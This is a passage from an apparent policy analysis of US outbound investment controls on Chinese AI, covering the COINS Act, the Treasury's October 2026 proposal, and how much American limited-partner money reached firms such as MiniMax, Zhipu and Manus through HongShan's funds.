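Until the end of 2025, the rules rested on an executive order and a national emergency that the president had to renew every year. The COINS Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, gave them a basis in statute. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains that the act did not change the rules immediately. It did order the Treasury to issue revised rules within 450 days. It also added Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the countries covered, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies. According to Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*, Congress authorised $150 million a year for the programme in fiscal 2026 and 2027, which suggests that it expects enforcement to go beyond a single fine.

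The act was lenient towards limited partners (LPs). According to *U.S. Outbound Investment Screening Program*, by the LP association ILPA, they can still rely on the existing exceptions when they invest with foreign managers, including contractual assurances. They also have no duties under the programme when they invest in an American fund, because the fund's American general partners are responsible for following the rules.

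### The October 2026 proposal

The Treasury published its proposed revision on 22 October 2026, and it is much stricter than the current rules. It would prohibit investment in a covered company that develops any AI system (the proposal uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI). The definition covers agent software, robots, drones and self-driving cars, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). The proposal would remove the compute thresholds, because AI is changing too fast for one number to identify the advanced models.

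Under the new rules, an investment in Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, that an American can now make and report would become illegal. So would an investment in a Chinese start-up with a far smaller model and no military customers. The rules would be easier to apply, since nobody would have to estimate training compute or guess at a developer's intentions, but they would end the attempt to separate dangerous AI from the rest. In 2024 the Treasury described its rules as targeted at a relatively narrow set of companies, which would be hard to say of the new ones.

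The proposal would also cover any company outside China that is under the "control or direction" of a Chinese person, including one whose management a Chinese citizen can direct by contract. This could include start-ups that move their headquarters to Singapore, as the AI company Manus did. American executives at foreign firms would also have to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct, whereas today they only have to stay out of prohibited ones. An American partner at a firm like HongShan would mostly have to report chip deals, since the AI deals would be prohibited.

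The proposed rules would apply only to investments above $50,000, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). In 2024 the Treasury had refused to set any general minimum, arguing that even small investments could bring a start-up valuable connections. Amidi's investment would still have been above the new threshold.

The exceptions for LPs will probably survive in some form, since the COINS Act kept them and the Treasury says it is reusing concepts from the current rules where the act allows. But an assurance would exclude an LP from many more deals. At the moment, an American endowment with an assurance covering only prohibited deals can share in HongShan's stake in a company like Moonshot, as long as it files a report. Under the proposal, the assurance would have to keep the endowment's money out of every covered Chinese AI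 company, and the endowment might reasonably decide not to invest in a Chinese technology fund on those terms. HongShan would also find it harder to get its other LPs to replace the American money in restricted deals, because those deals would make up more of the fund.

The Treasury is taking comments on its proposed rule until 7 December 2026 and must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. The current rules apply until the new ones take effect, and the proposal is not retroactive, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

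## Has American money kept reaching Chinese AI companies through HongShan?

American money has kept reaching Chinese AI companies through HongShan, most clearly in the case of MiniMax, a Shanghai company that develops language and video models. Just before MiniMax went public in January 2026, a HongShan fund owned 3.2 percent of it. American pension funds and universities had apparently invested in that fund in 2022. But HongShan has been slow to invest the money it raised that year, and Chinese AI companies now raise far more from other sources than HongShan could give them.

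### The $9 billion from 2022

Sequoia China raised about $9 billion in mid-2022 for four funds, ranging from seed to large late-stage investments. Lulu Chen (2022) reported in *Sequoia China has raised $9 billion to invest in tech* that all of China's venture and private equity funds together had raised only $6.2 billion in the first five months of that year. Investors offered Sequoia China about 50 percent more than it wanted.

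Accounts differ on how much of the money was American. Chen's sources said it came from pensions, endowments and family offices in the US, Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal attributed nearly all of it to American pension funds and endowments, and named Calpers, the pension fund for California's public employees, and the University of California. PitchBook estimated that about half was American.

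Chen did not say how much each region gave, so a large American majority is possible, but "nearly all" would leave very little from the three other regions. PitchBook's figure could be too low, because private endowments and rich families disclose much less than public pension funds. About half, or $4.5 billion, is therefore a cautious estimate, and the true figure may be much higher.

Three years later, HongShan had invested a quarter of this money, according to two people who spoke to The Information in about mid-2025. That is roughly $2.2 billion, of which perhaps $1.1 billion was American. Much of it probably went to companies outside AI. In 2022, a third of Sequoia China's companies were in technology, and the rest were in healthcare and consumer businesses. If HongShan divided the new money in the same way, less than $400 million of American money had gone into technology of any kind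 by about mid-2025, though the AI boom has probably raised technology's share.

The remaining $6.6 billion or so matters more for policy because the outbound rules exempt binding commitments made before the rules took effect. HongShan can therefore keep drawing this money from its investors and putting it into Chinese AI.

### Fundraising since the split

The Information blamed the slow pace on a weak Chinese economy and trade tensions, which left even the best firms short of good deals. HongShan responded partly by looking abroad. In 2024 it registered with financial regulators in Britain and Singapore under the name HSG Advisors, according to KrASIA's *China-focused private equity funds widen their scope under pressure*. Its Singapore team invested outside Chinese AI, in the payments company Kast and the crypto investment platform SoSoValue.

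The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that HongShan had also raised a renminbi fund of about $2.5 billion that year. Such a fund can invest in sensitive sectors more easily because it avoids China's limits on foreign investment and, if it has no American limited partners, US outbound investment rules. HongShan can therefore use renminbi to invest in an AI company with military customers and keep its dollars for less controversial deals.

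HongShan did not try to replace its 2022 dollar funds for several years, and had little need to while most of the money was unspent. By August 2026, according to press reports, it was in talks to raise at least $1.2 billion for its first dollar fund since the split. The minimum is less than a seventh of what it raised in 2022. American limited partners in the new fund would be making new commitments, so the larger ones would need assurances.

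Other Chinese firms have had the same trouble raising dollars. Managers in China raised 64 dollar-denominated funds worth more than $47 billion in 2018, but only five, worth $2.7 billion, in 2024. Most of that fall came before the outbound rules took effect in January 2025, so the rules can't be the main cause, although investors had known since 2023 that they were coming. Separately, the governor of Texas told state agencies in November 2024 to stop investing in China and to sell what they already owned there.

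### HongShan's AI developers

HongShan has backed at least four of China's main developers of large language models: Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. HongShan runs both dollar and renminbi funds, so a stake alone doesn't show whose money paid for it.

In its listing document of December 2025, MiniMax disclosed that HongShan Capital Growth Fund VII owned 3.22 percent of the company and the older Growth Fund VI owned another 0.59 percent. One of the four funds that Sequoia China raised in 2022 was called Sequoia Capital China Growth Fund VII, so the larger shareholder is almost certainly the same fund under its new name. Neil Shen is the sole owner of the company that ultimately controls both funds. The American limited partners have money in MiniMax but no control over it, and Sequoia is not in the chain of control.

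MiniMax also disclosed the share price in each of its private funding rounds, which gives a rough idea of what Fund VII paid. Sequoia China raised the fund after the first two rounds, and the price rose from $6.91 to $15.14 a share over the five later ones. If the fund bought its 9 million shares from MiniMax in those five rounds, it paid between $62 million and $136 million.

MiniMax raised about $1.56 billion privately in total, of which the fund supplied between 4 and 9 percent. If half of the fund's money was American, American investors supplied 2 to 4 percent of MiniMax's private funding through it. MiniMax would very probably have raised that much elsewhere.

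At the end of May 2026, MiniMax's shares traded at HK$840, according to Taibo's *MiniMax receives IPO guidance* (2026). At that price, Fund VII's stake was worth about $970 million, or between 7 and 16 times what the fund had paid, assuming it had not sold any shares. Restrictions on sales by existing shareholders were due to end in early July, and Taibo expected the price to swing widely when they did.

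Zhipu, by contrast, is a mainland Chinese company. In March 2025 it raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included two state-owned groups in Hangzhou, according to Caixin (2025). That would suit a renminbi fund, but mainland companies can also take foreign money, so this does not show which of HongShan's funds invested. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, and after that an American could not legally have joined its private rounds. Going by the Select Committee's report, Moonshot, which Sequoia China first backed in 2023, is not on the list. Its models have so far been small enough that Americans can invest in the company and report it afterwards.

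Sequoia Capital also has Chinese holdings outside HongShan's funds. It bought into ByteDance alongside Sequoia China, and the Select Committee had found no sale by either firm as of its February 2024 report. Sequoia's partners could also keep their personal stakes in HongShan's funds. The American firm and its partners can therefore still profit from Chinese technology, even though they no longer share in HongShan's carry.

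### Manus

Manus makes AI agents, which carry out tasks such as research or booking travel with little human help. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China with money from HongShan, Tencent and the Chinese venture firm ZhenFund. It launched its agent in March 2025, and within weeks Benchmark, a Californian venture firm, led a $75 million investment.

The US Treasury then asked Benchmark about the deal, since the outbound investment rules had come into force that January. It was unclear whether the rules covered the deal, because Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models and lawyers could argue about whether that counted as developing an AI system.

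In mid-2025 Manus moved its team to Singapore, closed most of its Chinese operations and cut staff. By December it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. The deal looked like a quick and profitable exit for HongShan to an American buyer.

China's commerce ministry began reviewing the sale in January 2026, and on 27 April the country's top economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo it, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026). Manus was subject to the order even though it had moved to Singapore. Meta cut its ties with Manus in June, and in August Manus announced that it would operate independently again and delete some user data.

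On 8 October Butterfly Effect, which makes Manus, said it had raised more than $500 million. Two Chinese investment firms, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, led the round, and HongShan, Tencent and ZhenFund invested again, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). KrASIA noted in early 2025 that the Pentagon had until recently listed IDG as having ties to China's military. Manus had reportedly been seeking a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay. It was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which would make it easier to list in Hong Kong in 2027 or later.

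The US government had questioned an American investment in Manus because the company might count as Chinese. A year later, the Chinese government decided that Manus was Chinese enough to order Meta's purchase of it reversed. HongShan invested in Manus before the sale to Meta and again after the companies had undone it. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal would make new American investment in companies like Manus even harder, but in this case China's order did more to keep American money out than the Treasury's inquiry.

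### How much American money used to matter

Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17 percent of all such deals. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of everything the companies raised. That total includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same deals, so the Americans contributed less than $40.2 billion.

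Chinese AI companies raised more than that in the first half of 2026 alone. Their total funding passed 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion), more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). The two sets of figures may define AI differently, but the change is too large for a difference in definition to explain. Even if HongShan had spent all of its remaining $6.6 billion on Chinese AI in those six months, it would have supplied about 15 percent of the total, and its American limited partners perhaps half of that.

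Much of the new money comes from the Chinese state. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to China's private equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Wency Chen, 2026). These figures come from one Chinese data provider and cover the whole market it tracks, not just AI, so the state's share of AI funding could be lower. Large technology companies are investing too. In October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). That round would be larger than the total Sequoia China raised in 2022.

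AI developers can also now sell shares to the public. Zhipu raised about $552 million in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. By June it was planning to raise another $2.2 billion in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). MiniMax raised about $710 million in Hong Kong, also in January. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, ADIA, made the largest advance commitment to buy MiniMax shares, at $65 million.

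These listings also let Americans invest in the companies without going through HongShan. The outbound rules generally exempt listed shares, so an American who was barred from Zhipu's last private rounds can now buy its shares in Hong Kong.

### Does restricting the money work?

The Select Committee and the Treasury argued for restrictions on the grounds that American investors bring expertise, contacts and credibility as well as money. MiniMax similarly told the Hong Kong exchange that it expected to benefit from its own investors' "knowledge and experience" as well as their capital. Companies routinely say this before they list, but there is no reason to think it false.

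This argument was stronger for Walden, whose founder sat on the board of SMIC, than it is for HongShan today. Since the split, the people who advise HongShan's companies work for HongShan, and an American backer such as a Massachusetts pension fund has no chip engineers to introduce to them. The credibility of having an American endowment as a backer also matters less in a boom, when companies hardly need it to attract money. Cong Yonggang of Fosun Capital, a Chinese venture investor, told a conference in 2026 that start-ups now name a price and give investors as little as three days to accept it.

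The main counterargument, from CSET researchers, is that most of the money was Chinese anyway. The figures for 2026 support this, but the argument is weaker for years when money is scarce. In 2022, when Chinese funds were struggling to raise anything, Sequoia China's American limited partners gave it billions of dollars that it could hold until the AI boom arrived. Foreign investors are easy to replace in 2026 but might not have been in 2022, and their money could become valuable again in the next slump.

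Restrictions also cost Americans money. If half of the money in Fund VII is American, the American limited partners' share of its MiniMax stake was worth several hundred million dollars in May 2026, even after HongShan's carry. If the rules had kept them out, other investors would have made that profit, and MiniMax would probably have developed the same models.

The US government would also lose information. The Select Committee could draw up its list of Chinese AI investments largely because American firms had made them and had to answer its letters. Today the Treasury learns about some deals because investors must report them. If it bans nearly all private investment in Chinese AI, as it proposed in October 2026, most of those reports will stop.
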